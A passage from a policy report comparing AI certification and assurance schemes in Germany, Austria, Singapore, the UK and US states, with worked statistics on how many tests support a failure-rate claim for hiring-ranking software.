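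The association also cites a survey of 1,009 people in which 73% called voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they trust most with safety checks, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose manufacturers. The TÜV companies sell such checks, and liking a seal in a survey is different from paying more for a product that has one, but neither point easily explains such a large gap in trust between testing organisations and manufacturers.

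Buyers may have trouble telling the TÜV marks apart, because a supplier could truthfully say "TÜV-certified AI" about several quite different checks. Individual TÜV companies have their own marks. The requirements for TÜV Saarland's mark, described in *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and begin with whether the product is an AI system and whether the law prohibits what it does. TÜV SÜD has a separate mark for low-risk AI, such as robots that plan their routes around a factory, and Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* lists energy efficiency among the criteria. The TÜV companies' AI laboratory is also working with the accountants PwC and others on a voluntary minimum standard for low-risk systems, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*.

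Austria already has a certificate for AI products, offered by TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV Austria, the Johannes Kepler University in Linz and a software research centre in Hagenberg. Ten days after the German announcement in September, TRUSTIFAI's managing director said in APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) that companies need not wait for future certification programmes. The assessors examine performance figures, robustness, secure software development and data protection, always for a defined field of application. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* also lists unjustified discrimination and automated decisions about individuals among its audit categories, and both matter for ranking software.

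TRUSTIFAI also sells gap analyses, which identify what a company still lacks before it applies for certification. TÜV Austria part-owns TRUSTIFAI and issues the certificates. A certifier may point out gaps as part of ordinary assessment work, but it may not advise the client on how to close them. A buyer could reasonably ask whether TRUSTIFAI's help included such advice.

### An emotion-recognition model and the Fraunhofer catalogue

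Public descriptions of these certificates contain few numbers, but Autischer and colleagues published the measurements from their assessment of an emotion-recognition model from an art installation.

Autischer and colleagues used Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue, which is essentially a long questionnaire with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor collects evidence for each criterion and uses it to argue that the system is good enough. The team first judged how much protection each dimension needed for this use. They then examined reliability and fairness, but lacked time for other dimensions with the same level of risk.

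The original model classified faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise, and got about 54% right. A review of the documents alone would have shown only that accuracy figure. When the researchers ran the model, they found that it gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, compared with 25% for an even split between four answers. They also measured entropy, which expresses how widely a model spreads its probabilities. The model scored 1.38, close to the maximum for four answers of about 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). Even when it picked the right emotion, it gave all four nearly equal probabilities.

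The team then built a larger network, added a third collection of photographs and labelled the faces by sex, race and age.

| Measurement | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in the chosen answer | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | No labels | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | No labels | nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
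| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | No labels | 45.61% |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of photographs. Higher confidence isn't always better. If the 78.7% is an average over all predictions, the new model is overconfident, because its accuracy is only 68%. The group results may also be inaccurate, because the researchers used software to estimate each person's race, sex and age from the photograph, and any wrong estimate counts the model's result towards the wrong group.

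The model passed on both dimensions. Its accuracy exceeded the 60% minimum, and the researchers judged a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups acceptable. They apparently set both limits themselves. The model passed despite its result for people over 70, because older people are not the installation's main audience and the team could find no more photographs of them. Autischer and colleagues say this problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. Their approach is sensible for an art installation, but a company selling ranking software could also define its main audience to exclude people for whom its product works poorly.

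Passing an assessment against the catalogue does not make the system conform to the AI Act. Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before the Act was final, and because it is not a harmonised standard, following it creates no presumption of conformity. The provider would still have to go through the Act's procedure for biometric systems, which include emotion recognition, and would need a notified body until the harmonised standards are complete. Whatever the system's score, an employer could not use it to infer its staff's emotions from their faces, because the Act has banned that use since February 2025 except for medical or safety purposes.

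### Singapore's pairs of companies and testers

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, started its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or similar output) with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the rules. Each application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or intended for use. An outside tester had to test the application, not only the underlying model, and audits of procedures did not count.

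The last two rules make the pilot unusually relevant to buyers. Most AI testing focuses on the large models, but an application adds documents, databases and instructions, any of which can go wrong. A language model may summarise a CV correctly and still rank candidates badly because the firm's software gave it last year's job description.

Twelve of the 17 applications were for the organisations' own staff, and twelve kept a person involved in the work. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Most organisations wanted to test whether the application was accurate and robust, whether it complied with the rules for its particular use, and whether it produced harmful content.

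The testers found it difficult to decide what to test and to find test data, since nobody had a suitable set ready. The AI Verify Foundation reports that they rarely used standard benchmarks except to check for harmful content, and mostly wrote test cases for each application. They relied mainly on people or other language models to grade the answers. Human grading is too slow for thousands of answers, and a language model can make systematic mistakes when grading, so people have to check samples of its grades. The Foundation also advises checking the intermediate steps. For software that ranks job applicants, that might mean checking which facts it extracted from a CV before checking how it ranked the applicant.

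Hiring tools were tested more than once. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes a test of a tool that helps employers screen candidates. The tester assessed the risks, applied controls, then tested how much risk remained. In a later round, the testing firm AIDX examined a feature of the job site JobStreet that explains to job seekers how well they fit an advertised job. In a variation on the paired-CV test, AIDX copied made-up candidates' profiles, changed details such as race, gender or the prestige of a former employer, and had a language model compare the feature's answers. The test did not cover age or disability. The whole assessment took AIDX 40 working days.

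The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study, but the company gets no regulatory approval, according to the OECD's page on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The case studies are useful for learning how to test AI applications but are poor evidence of how often those applications fail, because companies volunteer and the organisers choose applications that will teach them something new.

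AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that testers in the pilot had asked for common standards, so that two of them examining the same system would reach the same result. One also complained that testing was costly and complex for companies without much expertise in language models. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It would cover benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

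The testers also wanted accreditation, and the Foundation has since accredited a first group of firms. It checks their technical competence, finances and capacity to do the work. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". The technical check uses guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit, whose 2025 draft covered invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks. The draft did not list bias in rankings separately, so the supermarket chain should ask what a firm is accredited to test.

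### How many tests are enough

None of these schemes has a generally agreed number of tests. Statistics can supply a minimum, at least for failures one can count.

Suppose the laboratory takes a CV, changes only the name and counts a failure if the CV moves more than ten places in a list of 400. It repeats this with different CVs and sees no failures. If the software's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 299 tests in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So after 299 tests without a failure, the laboratory can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

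The general formula is n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it gives 2,995 tests. As an approximation, n clean tests support a failure rate below 3/n. The 2,000 pairs of CVs in the earlier example would therefore support a failure rate below about 0.15%.

"95% confidence" describes the test method, not the particular product. Software with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. But if a firm may retake the test with fresh CVs, such software could have a better than even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts, so a certifier has to count the failed attempts too.

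The test also often rejects good products. Software that fails once in 200 cases has half the permitted failure rate, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure. The laboratory can allow for bad luck by accepting one failure, but it then needs 473 tests to support the same statement.

### A separate result for each group

A test with no failures overall may provide almost no evidence about a small group. If only 15 of the 299 CVs came from applicants over 60, no failures among them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% for that group. The emotion-recognition model had the same problem with people over 70, but the researchers examined that group separately and found it.

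To show a rate below 1% for each of six groups, the laboratory needs six times 299 tests, or 1,794. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs 17,970. Testing combinations of characteristics also takes more tests. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, which require 11,960 tests even at the 1% level. If one failure in any group means rejection, software that fails only once in a thousand cases in every group has about a 17% chance of passing the 1,794 tests for six groups.

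Finding a few thousand realistic and varied CVs is harder than running them through software. AIDX had about 5,000 profiles for its bias tests, but it made them from only 30 to 45 candidates by rewording and altering each one. These variants can show whether wording affects the answer, but they are not 5,000 independent tests, because a fault that depends on a candidate's career may appear in all of that candidate's variants or in none. In the worst case, where each candidate's variants all pass or fail together, 45 candidates without a failure would only support a failure rate below about 6.4%.

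The calculations also assume that the test CVs resemble those the software will meet. For example, the laboratory might use last year's applications, on which the software fails 0.3% of the time. If a tenth of this year's applicants have a chatbot write their CVs in a new style, and the software fails on 8% of those, the overall failure rate rises to about 1.1%. Testing 3,000 more of last year's CVs would only make the estimate of the old rate more precise. The same problem arises if the chain uses software tested on warehouse jobs to hire pharmacists. It also arises when applicants hide instructions to the software in their CVs, because people looking for a weakness don't produce a random sample of inputs.

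### What happens to the certificate when the model changes

After an update, the test result no longer supports the inference at all, because the laboratory tested different software. The Singapore programme tells buyers that an accredited tester's assessment does not cover later changes. Sometimes the ten-person firm will have made the change itself, by retraining. But if it built the software on another company's language model, that company may replace the model, and the rankings may shift even if the firm has not changed its own code.

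A certification scheme can deal with this in several ways.

| Approach | What happens at an update | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Test every version | The new version has no certificate until it passes | A firm may put off useful repairs to avoid the cost |
| Freeze the certified version | Customers keep the old version until the firm applies again | Known faults remain, and a supplier may withdraw the old model |
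| Agree limits in advance | The firm reruns set tests and keeps the certificate if the results stay within the limits | Somebody has to check the firm's results |
| Test continuously | The certifier tests the product in use at short intervals | The certifier needs permanent access, and somebody has to pay for it |

Continuous testing has considerable support. Fathom, an American group that promotes independent checks of AI, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* that one-time checks do not suit models that change with updates. *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) reports similar views from a summit in Singapore, mainly about AI agents that act in live systems.

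They are right about one-time checks, but a continuous scheme needs a rule for handling failures. Suppose a good product fails once in a thousand cases and is tested with 299 new CVs each month. The chance of at least one failure during the year is about 97%. If a single failure were enough to withdraw the certificate, nearly every good product would lose it, but a scheme that ignored all failures would be useless. The scheme has to set the number of acceptable failures beforehand and include enough tests to distinguish bad luck from a real decline in the product.

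For the ranking software, limits agreed in advance are probably the best compromise. The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification uses a similar idea, but a voluntary scheme could be stricter about what counts as routine. After a monthly retraining, the firm would send the new version to the certifier, which would run it on CVs the firm has never seen. The certifier would have to replace these CVs from time to time, because a firm that knew them could tune the software to them. Running the old and new versions on the same CVs would show which applicants moved in the ranking, and a person could look at the largest changes. A new underlying model or a new use would need a full assessment.

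## United Kingdom: an assurance market and a proposed scheme for school software

Testing ranking software after every update requires skilled assessors, and the British government has decided to start there. Its September 2025 plan aims to build a profession of AI assessors and expressly excludes the certification of AI products. In November 2026, however, the Department for Education proposed certifying AI products for schools.

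Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, so no AI law requires a firm that sells hiring software there to have it assessed. The firm can still hire an assessor, a service known in Britain as "AI assurance". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes this as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The term is broader than conformity assessment, because an assurance company can report on the software without checking it against any stated requirement.

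### A market of uncertain quality

The government counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy. The government thinks this contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, but that is far from certain, and the document containing the forecast was written partly to promote the industry. Independent assessors make up a fairly small part of the market.

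Nobody can easily tell how good AI assurance providers' services are. People can already earn certificates in AI assurance, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

Skilled staff are also scarce. In a study for the government, the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI, found that AI auditors must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance, and that they need specialist knowledge of the sector. An auditor of the ranking software would need to understand the model, know discrimination law and have some idea of how a supermarket recruits. Assurance companies mostly train such people themselves, because the relevant courses are expensive and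 teach little that auditors can use.

Even a good auditor can do little without access to the system. The ten-person firm might refuse to show its training data because they would be valuable to a competitor. It might also not know what an auditor needs, and hand over thousands of real applicants' CVs when the auditor wanted only the test results. The UK government mentions secure enclaves as a technical remedy. These are protected computing environments in which an outsider can evaluate a system while its data stay private. The government's AI Security Institute has piloted them with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

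Finally, the government worries that testing methods will fall behind AI systems. Companies have little commercial reason to invest in new methods, and developers and assessors have few places to work on them together. The government therefore promised an £11 million innovation fund, to open for applications in spring 2026. An earlier competition, which ended in March 2025, gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits. Their work covered recruitment, among other areas, and the results are public, so the supermarket chain could look at them now.

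### Why the government chose people over procedures

To raise the quality of assurance, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, having their procedures (such as bias audits) certified, or relying on accreditation of assurance companies. With all three in place, the chain would know that the auditor was qualified, that her test with paired CVs followed a recognised method and that her employer was competent, but it would still have to read her report to find out whether the software ranks women fairly.

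The government chose to start with professionals because it thought the market too immature for the other approaches. Few companies have adopted the standards that a certified procedure would have to follow. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, the process took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not seek certification because of the cost. Assurance companies also combine their methods differently for each client, and certifying one method might lead people to think that experts agree on it when they don't.

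Accreditation had a similar problem, since assurance companies' services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write. The government thought that accredited certification of their management systems might be the most feasible form of accreditation for now. At the time, UKAS was still running a pilot for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. UKAS presents this work as support for the government's plan.

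One objection is that an examination for auditors also needs an agreed body of knowledge. If nobody knows the right way to measure bias in a ranking, it is unclear what the examiners should ask. The government partly concedes this, saying it may be too early to set up a regulated professional body.

Still, there is a decent case for its order of work. A competent auditor can drop a bad method as soon as a better one appears, without waiting for someone to revise a certified procedure. Qualifications do less to counter pressure from a paying client. Chartered accountants at KPMG approved the accounts of the construction company Carillion less than a year before it collapsed in January 2018.

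### The consortium's first year

The government launched its consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT, as chair. BCS was an obvious choice but hardly neutral, since it had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and says its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap".

In its first year the consortium has to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills different assurance jobs require, and map the information assessors need from their clients. A scheme for certifying professionals would come later and probably begin with auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The first year ends around June 2027, and it is unclear whether the consortium had finished any of this work by December 2026.

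The information map could help the ten-person firm soonest. If it showed, for example, that a bias audit normally requires the model's outputs, a description of the training data and a log of recent changes, the firm could prepare these before asking for quotes. An auditor could also cite the map when a client refused to provide something.

Who draws the map may affect how demanding it is. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the group that advises the consortium on behalf of companies that build, buy and use AI. These companies know which requests are practical, but those facing an audit also have an interest in keeping the list short. None of the roles techUK describes is for the people the software ranks.

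techUK also reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they put money into a company, and that insurers take it into account when deciding on cover. If so, the supermarket chain may not be the only one asking the firm for a report. But techUK's members include assurance companies, so one would like to see figures.

### What BSI will test

Some British assessors already offer services for particular products. In October 2026, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The schemes differ a good deal in what BSI examines. The last column of the table follows the descriptions in BSI's list of AI services, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

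| Service | What BSI examines | Described as accredited |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, the quality management system and supporting evidence, under the EU AI Act | Yes |
| Adapted language models | The model's performance and outputs, against measurable criteria | No |
| AI risk management | How well the maker identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product | No |

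The biometric service is for companies like the one selling face recognition to football stadiums, which may need an outside assessment before it can sell in the EU. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* also lists emotion recognition and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics, and BSI says its accreditation covers all three types. Before signing a contract, the face recognition company should still check that an EU member state has designated BSI as a notified body.

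The language-model service is for companies that have adapted a model for their own use. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* offers "objective evidence" that a model's outputs are accurate, relevant, safe and reliable. The ten-person firm could order this test if it had built its ranking software on another company's model. The result would depend on the criteria. The software could do very well on a test of how accurately it summarises CVs, even if nobody had compared its results for men and women.

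For the risk service, BSI uses the risk management framework from NIST, an American agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. It aims the service partly at products for which no law requires an assessment. The assessors look at one product, so their findings should be more useful to a buyer than a certificate for the whole organisation. However, both documents are guidance and neither sets a limit on bias. A firm that decided to tolerate a gap of 40 places between men and women might still do well in the assessment if it managed that risk carefully.

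An older BSI service, the AI performance assessment, probably suits the supermarket chain better than any of the new ones. In it, BSI checks a maker's claims about performance, bias and robustness. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* describes a BSI review of a face-recognition company, with tests on controlled datasets, checks for bias and trials with degraded data. The review confirmed the company's performance claims. A buyer still needs to read the claims, because modest ones are easier to confirm.

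UKAS has given BSI its first accreditation for certifying AI management systems. If BSI then tested the ranking software under a service outside that accreditation, the firm could truthfully write "tested by BSI, a UKAS-accredited certification body" in its brochure, and most readers would assume that the accreditation covered the test.

BSI also sells consulting, but says on its website that it cannot provide both consulting and certification to the same client where the two may conflict.

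### A certificate for school software

The Department for Education, which is responsible for schools in England, has moved slowly towards certification. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that the government rejected amendments to a schools bill that would have set standards for classroom technology. It promised only to "consider consulting" on a certificate for generative AI tools. Ministers announced a broader plan in October 2026, after the data protection regulator had found recurring compliance gaps in educational technology. *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) notes that they had not yet made clear whether companies would have to take part.

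The department published its proposals on 10 November 2026 and is taking comments until 4 February 2027, so the details may change. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and the management information systems in which schools keep their records. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) also lists filtering tools, which block harmful websites. Much of this software need not contain any AI.

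The department would run the scheme itself and certify that products meet safety requirements. A tutoring program that teaches fractions badly could presumably still be certified if it met those requirements. One proposed requirement, quoted in Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), is that companies design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

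That aim is sensible but difficult to test. Suppose a twelve-year-old tells an AI tutor that it is her only friend. An assessor could run several hundred such conversations and count how often the tutor encourages her to keep talking instead of suggesting she talk to an adult. The assessor could also just read the company's child-safety policy and record the requirement as met. Both would be checks against the same requirement, but only the conversations would show how the tutor behaves. "Minimise" also sets no limit, so someone at the department would still have to decide how many bad answers are too many.

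The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten educational platforms, warned Parliament about certification based on paperwork. It said in written evidence that existing approaches "do not test whether systems operate safely in real-world conditions", and asked for independent audits of how systems behave. This is surely the right approach for an AI tutor, although the institute does such audits itself and so has an interest in more of them.

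The UK government's *Generative AI* (2025) already contains safety standards for AI products in education, and an update in January 2026 added cognitive development to them. Developers can use the standards to check their own products, and schools can use them when choosing what to buy. The certificate would add an assessor from outside the company. This might count as second-party assessment under ISO's definitions, since the department represents the schools that use the products.

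### Voluntary, with a threat attached

Tes reports that products "will have to meet" the standards. As Lucas describes the scheme, however, participation might become a legal requirement, but only if too few companies joined. This puts more pressure on companies than South Korea's duty to try for certification, because companies that stay out may help bring about a law that forces them to join.

Low uptake is an odd trigger, though. If 90 of 100 products were certified, ministers could call the scheme a success and take no action on the other ten, which might well be the ones whose makers expected to fail. A rule triggered by harm, or by schools still buying uncertified products, would deal with those ten better.

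The scheme's effect would depend largely on what schools buy. A primary school with one part-time technician cannot examine an AI tutor, and education minister Paul Waugh said a week before the consultation that schools want to be certain the products they buy are safe, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026). If most schools bought only certified products, suppliers would in practice need a certificate to sell to them. If English schools kept buying the cheapest products, a careful supplier would have paid for changes that its competitors skipped. South Korea has gone further by requiring public bodies to give priority to certified high-impact AI.

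If the department ran the scheme itself, companies couldn't shop around for the most lenient certifier. Civil servants wouldn't lose their jobs when a client left, and even if the department charged fees, it would depend on them less than a private certifier does. But the same department would write the requirements, judge the products and answer to the public for the results. It would also hesitate to withdraw a certificate in the middle of term from a system that thousands of schools used for attendance registers and parents' phone numbers.

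### Assessors first or a certificate first

The two plans have separate origins but depend on each other. The school scheme needs people who can test an AI tutor, and the government's study of the market found that such people are hard to hire. A department that cannot find them will probably rely on reading documents instead of testing. The planned assurance profession needs customers and an agreed standard to work from.

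Starting with one class of buyer seems the better solution. The department knows roughly who will use the products and what could go wrong, so it can set requirements that would make no sense for AI in general. Assessors would then learn from real cases, and the consortium could use that experience when it decides what an auditor should know. The main risk is that schools trust the certificate too much in its early years, when the assessors are still learning.

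The supermarket chain gets less from this, because nobody in Britain has proposed a similar certificate for hiring software, though a trained auditor may be easier to find in a few years. Large employers could agree on a certificate themselves and refuse to buy ranking software without it. They would need to settle how large a gap between men and women they would accept, and some may not want to put that number in writing.

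## United States: legal protection for certified developers and federal testing before release

Several American states have considered giving AI developers some protection in court if a certified product later injures someone. Under these proposals, private bodies approved by the state would assess and certify the products. California's version, SB 813, became law in September 2026, after legislators had removed most of the protection.

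### What happened to SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025 with the backing of Fathom, which also argues for continuous checks of AI models. Under the first version, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional.

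The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives an example of how far the legal protection extended. In the example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the developer liable.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption". A court would assume that the developer had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence that it had not, and companies that merely used the product would get no protection. The bill still stalled that year, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

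By June 2026, California's SB 813 proposed a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). The governor signed the bill on 9 September without the commission. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers do not have to use. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

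That is a very small reward, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, as California's consumer lawyers had pointed out in 2025.

The clause covers more kinds of harm than the original bill. If a rejected applicant sued the ten-person firm or the supermarket chain for discrimination, either could mention an audit of the ranking software. But the applicant's lawyer would probably ask to see the report, and a recorded gap of 40 places between men and women would help the applicant. The law defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls and processes needed to comply with state law, so the auditor might never test the ranking.

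### How the protection would work in Minnesota

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), which was introduced in March, keeps the presumption. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among the laws enacted by August. The bill covers only claims for personal injury and property damage, and a job applicant who is turned down usually suffers neither. A better example of a developer it could protect is a company whose AI stops an excavator when somebody walks behind it.

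The state's commissioner of commerce would be responsible for licensing the verifiers but would delegate the work to an advisory council, whose members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them. Each verifier would write its own criteria. Its application would have to define an acceptable level of risk, set measurable targets and explain how it would test and monitor products. The commissioner could grant a licence only if the verifier was independent and every part of its plan was adequate. Each licence would name the risks it covered. For example, a licence might cover the risk of collisions on building sites, with a limit of one missed person in 10,000 test approaches.

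If a verified excavator hit a worker, the court would presume that the company was not liable. This presumption would apply only if the verification was valid at the time of the injury and the injury came from a risk that the verifier had examined. A verification for collisions would not help the company if the software caused a fire.

The verifier must revoke the verification if the company stops meeting its requirements, refuses to cooperate with monitoring or fails to make corrections. The company would keep the presumption for earlier injuries. If the verifier lost its licence, its clients would presumably lose their protection, because the bill requires verification by a licensed body.

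One of the grounds for revoking that licence seems badly drafted. The commissioner must revoke it if a verified product causes material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, but an acceptable risk is rarely zero. Suppose the verifier's plan accepts one serious injury per 10 million hours, and 5,000 excavators each work 2,000 hours a year, or 10 million hours in total. They would cause about one serious injury a year on average even if the product met its target exactly. The commissioner could let the verifier correct the problem first, but in this case the verifier would have nothing to correct.

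| Proposal | Who approves the verifier | What the developer gains in court |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Attorney general | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 after the first amendments | Attorney general | A presumption of due care |
| SB 813 as signed in 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The audit counts as relevant evidence |
| Minnesota's SF 4636 | Commissioner of commerce | A presumption against liability for the verified risk |

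Other states are at earlier stages. Ohio's HB 628 would create a similar licence and an advisory council in the attorney general's office (Maisva, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, 2026), and a House committee held hearings on it in March 2026. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom. Virginia's General Assembly ordered a study, due on 1 November 2026, of whether to license verifiers (*Chapter 426*).

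### The case for a reward

Supporters say that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write the tests themselves, and that a verifier can react faster. Under the Minnesota bill, a verifier can change its methods as soon as it notifies the commissioner, who has six months to reject the change. If the excavator verifier realised that its tests had never included people in dark clothing, it could add them within days. The EU's quality management standard for AI, by comparison, had no legal effect until three months after its adoption.

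The reward is meant to get firms to join voluntarily. Suppose the excavator company has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 million case, and the presumption would halve that chance. Verification would then be worth about $50,000 a year to the company, before counting any extra sales. Fathom's witness told Ohio legislators that school systems and health-care buyers might prefer verified products, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal.

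On this reasoning, the protection is worth most to firms whose products are most likely to hurt people. It makes sense to send verifiers to those firms first, but the people their products hurt also have the greatest need to be able to sue.

The largest AI developers may not need legal protection as a reward for certification. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that requires companies with revenue above $500 million that develop the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. Smaller firms would find an annual audit much harder to afford, so the case for voluntary certification is stronger for them.

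### Will verifiers compete on leniency?

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that verifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. As in most product certification, the assessed firm chooses and pays its assessor, but here each verifier also proposes its own criteria. If one verifier allowed an excavator to fail to detect one person in 10,000 approaches and another allowed one in 1,000, a company that failed the first assessment could go to the second verifier and, if it passed, get the same presumption in court.

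The sponsors reply that the state checks each verifier's plan and can take away its licence. After the committee's criticism, McNerney agreed to rules on conflicts of interest, including reports on verifiers' boards, donors and income from certification. The final California law forbids any payment that depends on the result of an assessment. Minnesota's verifiers would have to publish combined results every year, which might reveal whether one of them passed nearly everyone it assessed.

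These safeguards would help, but even with a flat fee, a disappointed client can hire another verifier the next year. Effective oversight depends mainly on whether officials can recognise a plan that is too easy, and several groups doubted that California's attorney general had the staff or expertise to do so. Verifiers' freedom to change their methods quickly makes this harder. In Minnesota, a verifier could weaken a test, describe the change as an improvement and use it for up to six months before the commissioner rejected it.

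Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations, itself included, were likely to qualify as verifiers, so it has an interest in the outcome. If there were only a few verifiers, they would be under less pressure to attract developers by being lenient, but the state would also find it harder to close one down.

### Will injured people lose remedies?

The original SB 813 took away legal remedies. The committee added that the bill would discourage companies from looking for faults in certified products, since a company that knew of a fault might be found to have acted intentionally and lose its protection. A coalition including the Children's Advocacy Institute asked McNerney to remove the legal shield and make regulation mandatory for developers.

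The sponsors' main answer was to make the protection rebuttable. How much this helps an injured person depends on the wording. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to show that the developer was careless, so California's amended presumption of due care would have changed fairly little. Minnesota's bill presumes that the developer is not liable at all. That presumption could also affect product liability claims in which the injured person normally needs to prove only that the product was defective, and the bill doesn't specify how much evidence would overcome it.

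An injured worker would also need access to the evidence, most of which the developer and the verifier hold. The Minnesota bill requires verifiers to keep their records for ten years but gives the worker no new right to see them. A presumption would be easier to defend if the developer could rely on it only after handing over the full assessment.

The objection about remedies applies strongly to the first California bill, less to Minnesota's and hardly at all to the law California passed. But developers' incentive to volunteer for verification shrank to the same degree. California's law will test whether they still volunteer when the main benefit is their customers' trust.

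### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government has meanwhile set up its own voluntary testing of models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the security agencies a larger role.

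The order gave them 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The order says that nothing in this section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

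Early access is sensible because, if a model can find serious flaws in hospital or banking software, the government has time to get them repaired before criminals can use the model.

But this testing is not certification. The threshold is classified, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the government may never publish it. Reaching the threshold indicates that a model could be dangerous, so it isn't a mark of approval. The order also doesn't define a passing result or provide for a certificate that a customer could check.

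The agencies test models only for cyber capabilities, so the results would not be evidence that ranking software built on those models is fair.

### When a developer can't easily refuse

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic, which had released its Fable 5 model three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and another advanced model for all users, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, and restored them on 1 July.

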